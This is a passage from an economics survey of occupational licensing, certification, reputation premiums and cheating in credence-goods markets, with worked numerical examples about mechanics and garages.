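The Swiss Regional Bankers Association shows what can happen without such checks. Regional banks founded it in 1971, partly to improve public confidence, but it had no board to monitor its members. In 1991 one regional bank, the Spar- und Leihkasse Thun, went into liquidation, and Gehrig and Jost report that its failure damaged the reputation of the association's other members. The association then created a board of examiners to set standards and audit compliance, with expulsion as the penalty. The episode fits the model's account of shared reputation, but it also shows that firms can take two decades to act on a common interest, and may do so only after one of them fails.

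The club in this model chooses the right quality for informed customers, whereas Leland's profession tends to choose too high a standard. They differ because each firm in the club is already the only seller on its island, so a strict standard can't protect it from competitors. Gehrig and Jost acknowledge that they leave out the trade-off between better quality and barriers to entry, which causes the problem in Leland's model. Their firms also choose their quality, while the quality of each of Leland's sellers is fixed.

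Even so, Gehrig and Jost make only a limited case for self-regulation. A government that knows as much as the firms can impose the same quality itself. The club has an advantage only if the firms know something the government doesn't, such as how much quality costs to produce. Suppose this cost is equally likely to be half or one and a half times its average. A club that adjusts its standard to the actual cost earns a third more profit on average, before the expense of checking members, than firms under a fixed government standard. But this is a gain in profit, and Gehrig and Jost find that a government would prefer self-regulation only if it gave enough weight to the firms' profits.

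### When buyers already allow for charlatans

In *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2019) argue that licensing can hurt consumers even when it improves quality. Berk had begun the work more or less assuming that licences protect consumers (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2018).

In the model, a small number of people have a valuable skill, and anyone else can pretend to have it. These charlatans provide nothing of value. Customers see an imperfect signal of each provider's skill, such as an examination grade, and pay more when the signal is better. Providers with very poor signals can't earn enough to stay, so the market has a minimum standard of its own.

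In the simplest case, every customer values real service at 1 and offering the service costs nothing. Suppose the worst provider still in the market has a 10 percent chance of being skilled. There are more would-be providers than customers, so competition drives that provider's price down to zero, and the customer gets an expected benefit of 0.1 for free. A provider with a 60 percent chance of being skilled can charge at most 0.5, because customers would otherwise prefer the free provider, so every customer has an expected gain of 0.1.

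If the government now publishes the name of every charlatan, only the few skilled providers are left, and customers bid their price up to 1. Customers who get the service pay everything it is worth to them and the rest go without, so no consumer gains even though quality is perfect.

If some customers value the service more than others, better information can benefit a few of them, but Berk and van Binsbergen show that it hurts consumers as a group when the skill is scarce enough. In one of their calculations, with one skilled provider for every five potential customers, the benefit to consumers is still more than twice as high when they can't be sure who is skilled.

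Licensing does further damage in this model because the signal is imperfect. A standard stricter than the market's own also excludes some skilled people who got a bad signal, so the combined gain of consumers and providers falls. Full information raises the combined gain, but providers gain more than the total increase, so consumers are worse off. Either policy raises the expected pay of skilled providers, and Berk and van Binsbergen suggest that this is why trade groups lobby for licences.

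In Berk and van Binsbergen's model, as in Akerlof's and Leland's, buyers pay only for the quality they expect. The price therefore reflects the risk of meeting a charlatan, but this does not explain why consumers do well in Berk and van Binsbergen's model. The models differ in how good sellers respond to a low price. In Akerlof's model, the owner of a good car keeps it. Berk and van Binsbergen's skilled providers have no better alternatives than the charlatans do, so they accept lower pay and stay, even though the charlatans take some of their income. A higher price attracts better sellers in Leland's model, but in Berk and van Binsbergen's it attracts more charlatans and no more skill. Berk and van Binsbergen identify this as the key difference.

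Their assumption is most plausible over a short period in a profession with long training. A rise in surgeons' pay can't produce many more surgeons next year, but it may do so in fifteen years. Berk and van Binsbergen accept that this could eventually make consumers better off. But they argue that if this benefit explained licensing, occupations with the scarcest skills should have the lightest rules, but doctors face much stricter rules than estate agents. They call this evidence anecdotal. It is also hard to interpret, because a bad doctor can do far more harm than a bad estate agent.

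In Berk and van Binsbergen's model, a compulsory standard never benefits consumers, even when charlatans can injure them. The risk of injury makes people more cautious, which raises the market's own standard. Certification, unlike licensing, can benefit consumers by identifying the charlatans if the harm is severe, the signals are poor and it costs little to enter the profession. Many people who were too frightened to buy would then do so.

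The assumption that customers know the odds is a more serious difficulty. If patients overestimate the skill of the people who treat them, charlatans can charge as much as competent practitioners, and low prices no longer compensate patients for the risk. Berk and van Binsbergen agree that intervention could then help, if the government knows more than the patients do. They doubt that customers are usually so naive and point to mutual funds, where managers who seem to destroy value control very little money. But investors can compare a fund's past returns with the market's, while Darby and Karni's appendix patient has no such record to consult.

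## Reputation and required training in Shapiro's models

Sellers in Akerlof's and Leland's models can't choose how good they are. In practice, most sellers can do a job well or badly, and they choose again with every customer. A bicycle mechanic who skips half the checks in an annual service saves time today, and the customer may find out only when a brake fails. This problem is called moral hazard, and the usual market remedy is reputation. Leland assumed that reputation would cost too much to solve the problem. The economist Carl Shapiro calculated how much buyers have to pay for reputation to work, and later asked whether a licence that requires training could help.

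### Why honest sellers must charge more than cost

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than other workmen of equal skill because customers trusted them with precious metals. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, built a model around this idea. They assumed that no court enforces promises, that firms place no value on honesty for its own sake, and that buyers can't tell before paying whether quality is above some minimum. They also assumed that buyers talk to one another, so that all of them know by the next period if a firm has cheated, and nobody pays that firm a high price again.

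Even when word about quality spreads perfectly, it doesn't keep firms honest at the ordinary competitive price. That price only just covers the cost of good work, so an honest firm makes no profit on future customers and loses nothing by driving them away. The price has to be above cost to give the firm a reason to stay honest.

*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) shows how far above cost the price must be. The derivation already appears in a 1980 working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*. Suppose a careful bicycle service costs the mechanic c = $10, and the most careless service he can still sell costs him c0 = $4. He does one service per period at a price p. If he does careless work at the careful price, he saves c − c0, or $6, once. From the next period on, customers treat him as careless, and he loses the profit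 of p − c that he would have earned every period. With an interest rate of r per period, that lost income is worth (p − c)/r today. Honesty therefore pays if (p − c)/r is at least c − c0, or

p − c ≥ r(c − c0).

If r is 0.05, the reputation premium must be at least $0.30, which makes the price $10.30.

Competition between new mechanics keeps the premium from going higher. A newcomer has no reputation, so customers will pay him only $4, the price of careless work. If they paid newcomers more, people could set up in business, do one bad job at a profit and disappear. An honest newcomer therefore loses $6 on his first service and recovers it at $0.30 a period, a return of exactly 5 percent. A larger premium would attract more mechanics.

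Shapiro treats the premium as a return on an investment in reputation. He warns that if an analyst leaves reputation out of a firm's assets, the firm will look unusually profitable, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that it has market power.

Established mechanics can't undercut one another either. One who offered careful work for $10.10 would have too little to lose by cheating, and customers who understood this would expect careless work. In *Reputation and Product Quality*, Allen (1984) reaches the same conclusion for firms whose price equals average cost but exceeds marginal cost. Customers can reason this way only if they know roughly what careful and careless work cost. Klein and Leffler reply that customers don't need to understand the theory if they have learned rules of thumb that work, such as trusting firms that advertise heavily.

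In Klein and Leffler's account, firms compete for the premium through advertising and other spending they can't recover, for example on signs, shop fittings or a celebrity's fee. This spending assures customers of quality because the firm loses its value if they leave. As evidence that people pay for such assurance, Klein and Leffler cite the aspirin market. Generic brands had 7 percent of the regular market but only 1 percent of the children's market, where parents presumably worry more about bad quality. The figures fit the theory, but parents may also be easier to persuade when buying for a child.

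Klein and Leffler's firms can also produce more when they cheat, which makes cheating more tempting. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a high enough premium still deters cheating as long as the cheat's extra output is less than 20 times what an honest firm would sell. Most goods meet this condition, but no premium would keep an issuer of money honest, because it can print more notes at almost no cost.

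### When buyers rarely notice

So far, a bad job always comes to light after one period. But buyers may fail to detect some attributes, such as safety features, even after use, and Shapiro allows for this too. Let d be the detection probability, the chance per period that buyers discover a cut in quality. A mechanic who cheats once still saves c − c0, but he loses his future premiums only with probability d. Honesty now pays if

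p − c ≥ r(c − c0)/d.

Shapiro states his condition for small changes in quality, and adding up these changes from the lowest quality gives this formula. The same premium deters a mechanic who plans to cheat in every period until someone notices.

| Detection probability d | Premium | Price of careful service | Average number of periods before customers recognise a careful newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
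| 1 | $0.30 | $10.30 | 1 |
| 0.1 | $3 | $13 | 10 |
| 0.01 | $30 | $40 | 100 |

The last column uses Shapiro's assumption that buyers are as slow to notice good work as bad. A careful newcomer loses $6 on every service until customers recognise his good work. If a period is a year and d is 0.01, being careful will probably not become profitable in his lifetime.

Customers will give up on careful service well before the premium reaches $30. Suppose careful work is worth $15 more to them than careless work and costs $6 more to provide. They will then accept a premium of at most $9, which is enough only if d is at least 0.3/9, or about one in 30. If d is lower, mechanics can sell only careless work, even though careful work would be worth more than its extra cost.

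Reputation therefore fails before a good becomes a pure credence good, for which d is zero. When d is zero, even an enormous premium does not deter cheating, because a cheat also collects it forever. Darby and Karni's surgeon could charge ten times the usual fee and still have no financial reason not to remove a healthy appendix.

Delay has a similar effect. If customers are certain to discover a bad job but need n periods to do so, a seller who cheats can save c − c0 in each of those periods before the price falls. The premium must then be ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)(c − c0). At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, this is about $0.30 for a lag of one year and $3.77 for a lag of ten years, as with medical implants that take a decade to fail.

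Infrequent purchases also raise the premium, because a seller who cheats keeps the money for longer before risking the next sale. Klein and Leffler suggest that franchise chains exist partly to shorten the time between purchases, since a traveller who never returns to one branch may eat at another next week.

Reputation can also reward good sellers with more customers, as Rogerson (1983) found in *Reputation and Product Quality* for markets where buyers judge quality imperfectly even after use. Good sellers lose fewer customers to dissatisfaction and gain more by word of mouth. This helps if some customers can tell that something went wrong, but it does not deter a garage from replacing brake shoes needlessly, because the driver is satisfied and may recommend the garage.

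### What a minimum standard does to the premium

The premium depends on c0, the cost of the worst work a seller can get away with selling. A minimum quality standard raises that cost. Suppose the law bans the most careless bicycle services, and the cheapest lawful one costs $7 to provide instead of $4. A cheat can then save only $3. If d is 0.1, the premium falls from $3 to $1.50, and the price of careful service falls from $13 to $11.50. The premium falls by more when cheating is harder to detect. If d is 0.01, it falls by $15.

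Buyers in Shapiro's model always get the quality they expect, so the argument for a standard does not depend on protecting them from quacks. They benefit from a standard because it lowers the cost of keeping sellers honest. If they could see quality before buying, there would be no reason for a standard in the model.

Shapiro finds that a higher standard hurts the buyers who care least about quality and benefits the rest. A customer who only wants her tyres pumped and her chain oiled for $4 must now pay $7 or go without. Some of the buyers who benefit were already buying the lowest quality. They would have paid the extra cost of somewhat better work, but not the premium on top of it. Now they can get better work without the premium, because work that only just meets the standard sells at cost.

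In this model, the best standard is always high enough to exclude some goods that some buyers would choose even if they could see quality perfectly.

Sellers with good reputations also lose. When d is 1, such a reputation is worth $6.30 to the mechanic, counting this period's premium. Raising c0 to $7 halves its value, because a newcomer can now build the same reputation for half the initial loss. In Leland's model, the best sellers gain from a stricter standard because it reduces the number of competitors, but in Shapiro's model anyone who meets the standard can still enter. If established firms lobby for a higher minimum, they probably expect it to keep competitors out, in which case Shapiro's argument for the standard is a poor guide to its effects.

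Better information can also reduce the premium. If d rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the premium falls from $3 to $1.50, as it did under the standard, but the $4 service stays on sale. In *Product Differentiation and Imperfect Information* (1982), a report for the US Federal Trade Commission, Shapiro recommended that the government subsidise product information or help to provide it. He thought that other intervention, apart from preventing misleading advertising, was unlikely to improve matters, although he identified conditions under which quality standards would. One argument for a standard is that when low-quality goods are on sale, a buyer has to try more products before finding one she likes.

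Enforcing a standard for legal advice or medical diagnosis would require a second expert to repeat much of the job. Checking whether the seller has completed a course is much easier.

### Requiring training instead

Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, analyses licences that require professionals to invest a minimum amount in their skills. Klee (2013), in *How Do Professional Licensing Regulations Affect Practitioners*, contrasts the assumptions behind the two main models of licensing. Leland assumes that the regulator can observe quality, whereas Shapiro assumes that it can observe training but not quality.

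Training helps in Shapiro's model because it reduces the extra cost of doing a job well, so the seller has less to gain by skimping. His 1980 paper had already mentioned this cost reduction and compared a worker's training to the expensive machinery that makes good service cheaper for a repair shop to provide.

The bicycle example can show how this works, using illustrative numbers that don't come from Shapiro. Suppose a yearly course teaches mechanics to find faults faster. It reduces the cost of a careful service from $10 to $8 and leaves the cost of a careless one at $4. The course fee adds $2.50 to the cost of every service a trained mechanic does, careful or careless.

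The course isn't worth taking on production costs alone, since it saves $2 and costs $2.50. But a trained mechanic who cheats saves $4 instead of $6, so with d at 0.1, the necessary premium falls from $3 to $2. The price of careful work is then $8 + $2.50 + $2 = $12.50, compared with $13 without the course.

If customers can't see who has taken the course, nobody will take it. Customers can't trust a mechanic who charges $12.50, because he might be untrained, and an untrained mechanic would earn more by cheating at that price. So careful service still costs $13, and at that price a mechanic who takes the course earns $0.50 less per job than one who doesn't.

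A licence solves this problem. Customers know that every mechanic has taken the course, so they can trust one who charges $12.50 for careful service instead of $13. Customers who were put off by the higher price may start to buy it. However, mechanics who do the most basic work must take the course too, which raises the price of that work from $4 to $6.50.

In Shapiro's general result, licensing likewise tends to benefit consumers who value quality highly at the expense of those who don't. If training is unobservable, licensing may raise total welfare.

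The result changes if customers can see whether a mechanic is trained. Trained mechanics can then earn customers' trust and charge $12.50 without a licence, while untrained ones still sell the basic service for $4. Requiring a licence doesn't benefit customers who choose trained mechanics, and it takes the cheaper service away from those who prefer it. Shapiro calls licensing "Pareto-worsening" in this case, meaning that some people lose and nobody gains.

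Required training supplements reputation in this model. Evans and Guinnane (2005), in *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation*, note that Shapiro's sellers can build individual reputations. In the bicycle example, a licensed newcomer can charge only $6.50 at first, although careful work costs him $10.50 including the course. He loses $4 on each job until customers notice his care, but would lose $6 if there were no course. Training therefore makes it cheaper to start an honest career as well as to continue one.

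Training can keep sellers honest in another way if they pay for it once, before they start work. A lawyer spends years acquiring skills that have little value in most other jobs, and a lawyer caught cheating can't get those years back. Klein and Leffler include this sort of investment among those that assure quality because sellers stand to lose them if they cheat. It deters cheating more if a licensing board can end the lawyer's career, and less if people with a ruined reputation can move to a town where nobody has heard of them.

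Gittleman, Klee and Kleiner read Shapiro's theory differently. They say licensing encourages people to invest in skills because it limits competition from low-skilled substitutes who claim to be able to do the work. This gives people another reason to train, whereas in the bicycle example they train only because the law requires it.

### Certificates for training

In the bicycle example, a certificate does better than a licence. If customers can see who has passed the course, those who want careful work pay $12.50 and those who want basic work still pay $4. Klee reached a similar conclusion in a 2010 extension of Shapiro's model, in which certification never produces lower total welfare than licensing. It sometimes produces higher welfare, but only if licensing would make some practitioners train more than they otherwise would. If every mechanic would have taken the course anyway, requiring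 it has the same effect as certifying it.

Shapiro himself was less favourable to certification. He found that it may lead professionals to invest too much in training to signal their quality. Certification can then leave some people worse off and nobody better off than under licensing, or even under no rule at all. For example, if customers see a second training course as a sign of a better mechanic, every mechanic may feel obliged to take one, even if it does little for their work.

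Klee's brief summary of his extension doesn't explain how it avoids this problem, but the design of the certificate may be part of the answer. Under Shapiro's form of certification, consumers learn how much training each professional has, so a professional can always stand out by taking more. A certificate that shows only whether someone has the training a licence would require gives no credit for further training. Such a certificate would avoid the problem only if customers looked for it and ignored other diplomas.

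### Training that does not help

A useful course can still fail to make sellers more honest, because training reduces moral hazard only if it makes careful work cheaper relative to careless work. Suppose the course makes mechanics faster at everything, cutting the cost of careful and careless work alike by $2. A cheat still saves $6, so the premium stays at $3. With the fee, the price of careful service comes to $13.50, more than customers paid without the course.

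If the course teaches nothing useful, the licence only adds $2.50 to every price. Careful service then costs $15.50 and basic service $6.50, so all customers are worse off. Cox and Foster found that many occupational licensing restrictions do not appear to raise the quality of professionals' services. Shapiro's argument does not support those restrictions, however hard it is for buyers to judge the work.

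Klee tested an earlier step in the argument, whether stricter licensing leads to more training. He compared the rules for accountants, attorneys, cosmetologists and teachers across American states and over time, and matched them with answers to a national household survey. Stricter rules were not associated with more people taking vocational classes. The results for training since the start of the current job were mixed. Attorneys were about 19 percent more likely to have had such training in states that required an examination to transfer a licence from another state. Teachers were about 20 percent less likely to have had it in states that did not accept a professional education degree.

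These results are only weak evidence against Shapiro, because most of the training a licence requires takes place before people start work, and Klee's two measures largely miss it. The results do suggest that a stricter entry rule doesn't reliably lead practitioners to keep learning afterwards, which Kessel had already identified as a weakness of medical licensing.

### Sellers who are about to leave

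The premiums calculated so far assume the seller expects to stay in business indefinitely. A mechanic in his last year before retirement has no future premiums to lose, so he can save $6 on each service by doing it carelessly.

Klein and Leffler show that reputation can't sustain good quality if buyers know which year will be the seller's last. Buyers won't pay for good quality in the final year because they don't expect to get it. The seller then has nothing to lose by doing poor work the year before, so buyers won't pay for good quality then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the seller never has a reason to do good work, however high the premium.

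The argument fails if nobody can name a year by which the seller will certainly have left. Suppose each year has a 5 percent chance of being a mechanic's last, and he doesn't know in advance which one will be. Reputation still works, but he values future premiums less, so when detection is certain the premium has to rise from $0.30 to about $0.63.

Uncertainty doesn't help when only the seller knows his plans. A mechanic who has privately decided to close in December can charge the full price until then, and the threat of losing his licence won't deter him from bad work. If he can sell the business under its existing name, he has a reason to protect that name, but only from faults that will come to light before the sale. A bond that he forfeits for bad work would be a better deterrent, and Klein and Leffler mention this as one way to back up a quality regulation. The authorities would have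 to hold the bond for some years after a seller retired, and perhaps for decades if he had supplied a slow-failing implant.

### Reputations that belong to a group

A seller also has less reason to be honest if customers can't tell him apart from others in the trade. Suppose 20 mechanics share an unmarked counter, and a customer who gets bad service never comes back. Only one in 20 of her future visits would have gone to the mechanic who cheated her, so he bears a twentieth of the loss. Even if she always notices bad work, the premium needed to keep him honest is 20 times as large, $6 instead of $0.30. This is why the firms in Gehrig and Jost's club check one another.

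A bad collective reputation can last longer than the people who earned it. Evans and Guinnane describe a 1996 model by Jean Tirole in which employers observe a worker's conduct imperfectly and can't distinguish him from earlier generations. If those generations were corrupt, employers don't trust him, and he gains little by being honest. He therefore acts corruptly too, as they expect, and the next generation inherits the same reputation.

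Professional bodies often appeal to shared reputation when they ask for control over neighbouring occupations. In the United Kingdom, physicians have objected to letting nurses perform procedures once reserved for doctors, and lawyers have objected to letting licensed conveyancers handle house sales, partly on the grounds that bad work by the newcomers would damage their own reputation. Evans and Guinnane asked when this argument is sound.

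In Evans and Guinnane's model, customers buy from randomly chosen sellers and never meet the same one twice. No seller can build an individual reputation, so each group of sellers appoints an auditor to enforce a standard. Customers can see which group a seller belongs to. If the two groups' costs of providing good quality are unrelated, bad work in one group gives customers no reason to doubt the other, and the professional bodies' complaint has no basis. One group's conduct can affect the other's reputation if both have the same costs, but Evans and Guinnane do not consider even this a strong argument for a common regulator.

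A common regulator could still be useful if it gave both groups a reputation for the same high quality. But customers may suspect it of accepting lower quality from the group for which good work is more expensive. Evans and Guinnane find that a common reputation is credible only if the groups' costs are not too different and additional customers are cheaper to serve than the first ones. Under those conditions, good quality in one group makes customers more willing to buy from the other. The second group then has more customers, and each additional one costs less to serve, so it gains more by keeping its quality high.

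German credit cooperatives show how hard this can be to achieve. In the nineteenth century these small banks had two main associations, a mostly urban one led by Hermann Schulze-Delitzsch and an overwhelmingly rural one associated with Friedrich Wilhelm Raiffeisen. The urban association argued that the public saw all credit cooperatives as alike, so bad news about a rural one could hurt its own members. It campaigned for compulsory audits, and an 1889 law required one every two years, usually by a private auditing association. Each group kept complaining that the other's standards were too low, and their associations merged only in the 1920s.

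The cooperatives had some reason to think that depositors confused them, whereas patients can usually tell a nurse from a doctor. Evans and Guinnane conclude that where customers can tell two groups apart and the conditions for a common reputation are missing, the presumption must be that a monopoly licence is meant to restrict competition.

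## When the seller also decides what the buyer needs

Shapiro's bicycle customer knows she wants a careful annual service and worries only about whether she will get one. The driver with grinding brakes also needs the mechanic to tell her which job to buy. Whether he has any reason to sell her the wrong one depends mostly on his prices, what she can check and how easily she can go elsewhere.

### Three ways to cheat

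Suppose a car won't start because of either a loose cable, which is a minor fault, or a dead starter motor, which is a major one. The driver doesn't know which it is. Fitting a new motor fixes either fault, but tightening the cable fixes only the minor one.

A mechanic undertreats if he tightens the cable when the motor is dead, overtreats if he fits a new motor when the cable was loose, and overcharges if he tightens the cable but bills the driver for a motor. As Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out, three of the four combinations of fault and repair leave her with a working car, so she can detect only undertreatment. Overcharging wastes nothing at first, since it only moves money from the driver to the garage, but it does damage later if drivers who expect it put off repairs.

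Overtreatment pays only where something prevents overcharging. Suppose the garage charges $50 to tighten the cable, which costs it $20, and $100 to fit a motor, which costs it $60. If the driver can't see what the garage did, it profits most by tightening the cable and billing her for a motor, which earns $80. Actually fitting the motor would earn only $40, so the garage has no reason to do it.

If she asks for the old part and can recognise it, the garage can no longer earn $80 by billing for a motor it didn't fit. But it can earn $40 by fitting a needless motor and only $30 on the honest job, so it fits the motor. She pays $100, as she would have under the false bill, but her checking has led the garage to waste $40 of parts and labour. Verifiability protects her only if prices don't make the needless motor more profitable than the honest job.

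### When prices can keep sellers honest

By 2006 economists had published many models of cheating experts, and their conclusions conflicted. Dulleck and Kerschbamer showed that most of the conflicts came from a few assumptions. In their own model, sellers diagnose perfectly and post a price for each repair before customers arrive, and customers know what each repair costs the seller. The market then produces honest diagnoses at no extra cost if three conditions hold:

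- Customers are alike. They all have the same chance of a major fault and value a working car equally.
- A customer who accepts a diagnosis has to buy the repair from the same seller. This is roughly true of a gearbox, where the mechanic has done much of the work by the time he has found the fault.
- There is liability, verifiability or both.

Customers in this model can't judge a diagnosis, but they can see the prices. If one repair is more profitable than the other, they expect the seller to recommend it whatever the fault, and they will pay only what a repair chosen that way is worth to them. A seller therefore earns most by posting prices that give him no reason to lie.

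### A worked example

The 2011 experiment by Dulleck and colleagues uses numbers that make the argument easy to follow. A customer's car has a major fault with probability 0.5. A working car is worth 10 to her and a broken one nothing. The minor repair costs the seller 2 and the major one 6. If they don't trade, the customer and seller each get 1.6. Prices are whole numbers, and each customer meets one seller.

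An honest seller's average cost is 4, so honest trade creates a gain of 6 for the buyer and seller to share, well above the combined 3.2 they get if they don't trade.

With **neither safeguard**, the seller earns most by doing the minor repair and billing for the major one, whatever prices he posts. The minor repair fixes half the cars, so the service is worth 5 on average. The customer wants to keep at least 1.6, so she will pay at most 3.4, or 3 in whole numbers. At that price the seller earns 3 − 2 = 1. He gets 1.6 if he doesn't trade, so he stays out and the market closes.

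**Liability only.** The seller must now fix the car, but he can bill for either repair, so he always bills for the more expensive one. The customer knows this and considers only the higher price, p. She accepts if 10 − p is at least 1.6, so he charges 8. He receives 8 whichever repair he does, and an unnecessary major repair would cost him 4 more, so he does the cheapest repair that works. His average profit is 8 − 4 = 4, and she keeps 2.

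**Verifiability only.** The seller must bill for the repair he did, but he can choose the wrong one. He has no reason to do so if both repairs earn the same margin:

major price − 6 = minor price − 2.

The major repair must therefore cost the customer exactly 4 more than the minor one. At prices of 6 and 10, she pays 8 on average and is left with 2. At 7 and 11, she would be left with only 1, so she would stay away. The seller therefore posts 6 and 10 and earns 4 on every customer.

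He earns less with other price lists. If he charges 5 for the minor repair and 10 for the major one, his margins are 3 and 4. The customer therefore expects a major repair every time, which would leave her with no net benefit, so she refuses. She would accept always getting a major repair, even when she needs only a minor one, at a price of 8, but he would then earn only 2. If the minor repair has the higher margin, she will pay no more than 3 for it, and he earns 1.

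| Safeguard | Prices for minor and major repair | Repair | Seller's average profit | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No acceptable price | None | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Liability | 8 for either | The one needed | 4 | 2 |
| Verifiability | 6 and 10 | The one needed | 4 | 2 |
| Both | 6 and 10, 7 and 9, or 8 and 8 | The one needed | 4 | 2 |

With both safeguards, the margin on the minor repair can be larger than on the major one, because liability stops the seller from using the minor repair on a major fault.

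If customers can choose among four sellers, prices fall and customers get most of the gain, but the repairs stay the same. Competition does not replace the safeguards. Dulleck and colleagues predict that, with neither safeguard in place, trade resumes at a price of 3, because one seller can serve several customers at a small margin. Every customer then gets the minor repair, and the market achieves less than a seventh of the possible gain.

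### How fragile equal margins are

At prices of 6 and 10, the seller gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that he is honest when it costs him nothing, and they note that a slight feeling of guilt would be enough to make him so. But a slight advantage in selling one of the repairs would be enough to make him dishonest. The equal-margins result also requires customers to know the seller's costs, because otherwise they can't tell which repair he would rather sell. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this a very strong assumption. In the laboratory, liability worked much as predicted, but verifiability did not.

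Equal margins would also lead to odd prices. Suppose a car needs either a $1 fuse or a $3,000 engine. If the garage makes $500 on the engine, it would have to charge $501 for the fuse to earn the same margin. Dulleck and Kerschbamer expect most customers to punish such a garage with malicious gossip. The garage therefore takes a small margin on fuses and a large one on engines, so customers are right to be suspicious when it recommends an engine.

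Liability has the same two problems as insurance against failed treatment. A bad result doesn't show who was at fault, and full cover gives the customer less reason to take care. A bad repair may hold for a few months, so the seller has to stay liable for longer than that, which makes both problems worse. American health maintenance organisations treat their members for a fixed fee, which is the kind of pricing that suits liability. But they have also sought legal relief from liability, sometimes successfully, and without liability a fixed fee rewards undertreatment.

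Taxis come closer to the ideal. The meter records the trip and the passenger pays on arrival, so both safeguards are more or less in place, and the remaining risk is that the driver takes a detour. A fixed charge at the start of each trip reduces that risk by making short trips relatively profitable, which is the pattern of margins that works best in the model. The charge is less effective at quiet times, when a driver with no other passengers to pick up loses no fares by taking a longer route.

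### Customers who differ

When customers differ, a seller with market power may earn more by treating some of them badly. Dulleck and Kerschbamer make this argument for a monopolist whose work customers can verify, and the numbers from the experiment can illustrate it. Suppose half the customers have newer cars, with a 25 percent chance of a major fault, and half have older cars, with a 75 percent chance. The seller can't tell them apart when he sets his prices.

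Prices of 5 and 9 would attract everyone and earn him 3 per customer. Prices of 7 and 11 would earn him 5 on each newer car, but owners of older cars would stay away because they would expect to pay 10. He can do better by offering a second price list alongside the 7 and 11 list. The second list charges 8 for a major repair and so little for a minor one that nobody expects him to recommend it. Owners of older cars choose this list and get a major repair every time. He earns 2 on each of them and still earns 5 on each newer car, an average of 3.5 per customer.

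A quarter of the older cars get a major repair they didn't need. The seller won't offer their owners an honest diagnosis at prices of 5 and 9, because the owners of newer cars, who pay more for honesty, would switch to that offer. The risk of overtreatment keeps them from choosing the cheaper offer. If customers differ in how much they value a working car rather than in their risk, the seller undertreats some of them. Both overtreatment and undertreatment disappear if competition between sellers brings prices down to cost.

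Fong (2005), in *When Do Experts Cheat and Whom Do They Target?*, also treats cheating as a substitute for price discrimination, but his expert can see the differences between customers. In the version that Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe, a single expert must fix the problem, customers can't verify what he did, and he has to offer everyone the same price list. Customers who put a low value on the repair refuse the expensive one often enough to make lying to them unprofitable. Customers who value it more are willing to pay that price. The expert can't post higher prices for them, so he sometimes charges them more by billing a minor repair as a major one. Fong finds that experts target customers who value the service highly and those who are costly to serve.

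### Second opinions

Customers should be harder to cheat if they can take a diagnosis to another expert. Wolinsky (1991), in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, a working paper published as an article in 1993, found that this freedom can lead experts to specialise and customers to pay for more than one diagnosis.

The worked example shows why. With liability, no verifiability and competing garages, every garage charges 4 for any fault, the average cost of an honest repair, so drivers with minor faults subsidise those with major ones. Suppose visiting another garage costs a driver 1 in time and fees. A new garage could offer to fix minor faults for 2.50 and turn away everyone else. A driver who tries it first pays 2.50 half the time and 4 + 1 = 5 the other half, or 3.75 on average, so every driver tries it first. The old garages now see only major faults, which cost them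 6 to fix, so they have to charge 6.

In the end some garages fix minor faults for 2 and others fix major ones for 6. The cheap garages are honest, because liability stops them from patching up a major fault and a driver told she has one will leave. The average driver now spends 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (6 + 1) = 4.50 instead of 4. The extra 0.50 pays for second diagnoses that reveal nothing new. In this example the single price survives only if visiting another garage costs at least 2. According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer, Wolinsky compares the pattern to backyard garages that do small repairs and certified dealers that do everything.

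Garages don't specialise when customers can verify the work, because each repair can then have a price close to its own cost and no customer subsidises another. If customers can't verify the work and a rule restricts how garages set prices, the result can be worse than specialisation. Garages then sometimes overcharge, and some customers reject an expensive diagnosis and pay for a second one.

Wolinsky also considered how experts sell their services. Experts tend to give binding estimates when diagnosis is cheap and accurate, and customers shop around. When diagnosis is expensive or unreliable, customers tend to pay after the work, and experts' concern for their reputation has to keep them honest.

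Cheaper second opinions can either reduce or increase cheating. *Search and Competition in Expert Markets* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models customers who visit experts one at a time, collecting diagnoses and prices. If overtreatment is already common, cheaper search mainly increases competition among experts who recommend the major treatment, and makes honesty more attractive. If overtreatment is less common, cheaper search mainly reduces the profit from honestly recommending the minor treatment, and more experts lie. Once search is cheap enough, all experts in the model are honest and the expected profit on the two treatments is equal. This extends the equal-margins result to markets where prices vary from seller to seller.

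### Busy and idle experts

A seller's true margin also depends on what else he could do with his time. Many garages charge by the hour, so a three-hour job earns three times as much as a one-hour job. The longer job is more attractive if the garage would otherwise be empty, but not if there is a queue, because it then displaces two other one-hour jobs.

In *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, Emons models experts who commit a fixed number of hours to the trade and divide them between diagnosis and repair. An expert with too many customers is honest if an hour of diagnosis earns as much as an hour of repair. An expert with too few customers will repair things that aren't broken as long as repairs earn anything.

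Emons nevertheless finds that the market produces honest service in both situations. When experts are scarce, they charge as much as customers will pay, at prices that make an hour of either activity equally profitable. When they have spare time, competition drives the price of repairs to zero, which removes the temptation. This second result is hard to rely on, because the idle expert's temptation remains if an insurer's fee schedule or a trade's customary rates keep prices up when business is slack. Dulleck and Kerschbamer advise customers, half seriously, to choose an expert with a long queue.

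### Repairs that are meant to fail

Most of these models stop after one repair. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) models a customer who can return to the same expert or look for another if the problem persists. Some experts are honest and the rest maximise profit. Prices are fixed, and the major treatment is more profitable. The profit-maximising experts may then sell major treatments for minor problems and minor treatments for major ones, whereas earlier models produced only one kind of mistreatment at a time.

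Under one set of prices in the paper, the minor treatment costs 2, the major treatment costs 5, finding a new expert costs 1 and returning to the old one is free. Suppose also that half the experts are honest and half the problems are minor. If dishonest experts always lie to new customers, a recommendation to a new customer is as likely to be false as true, so it provides no information.

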